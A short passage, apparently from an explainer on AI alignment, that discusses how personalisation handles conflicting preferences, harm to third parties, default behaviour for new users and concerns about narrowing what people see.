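| Weights add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.75 |

Ann and Bo keep the same views, but the heart goes to the second patient under the first rule and to the first patient under the second.

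Personalisation avoids such comparisons when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. If Ann likes short answers and Bo likes long ones, both can have what they want, and nobody needs to know whose preference is stronger. Personalisation cannot resolve a conflict between two patients who need the same donor heart. A request for help with harassing a neighbour also affects the neighbour, whose preferences are not in the user's reward model. Developers also have to choose default behaviour for new users before they have any record of what those users like.

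Halpern and colleagues add that fitting a model to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs, and that some researchers therefore want limits on personalisation. Letting each user set their own limits would defeat the purpose, so developers or public bodies would again have to decide whose judgments count.
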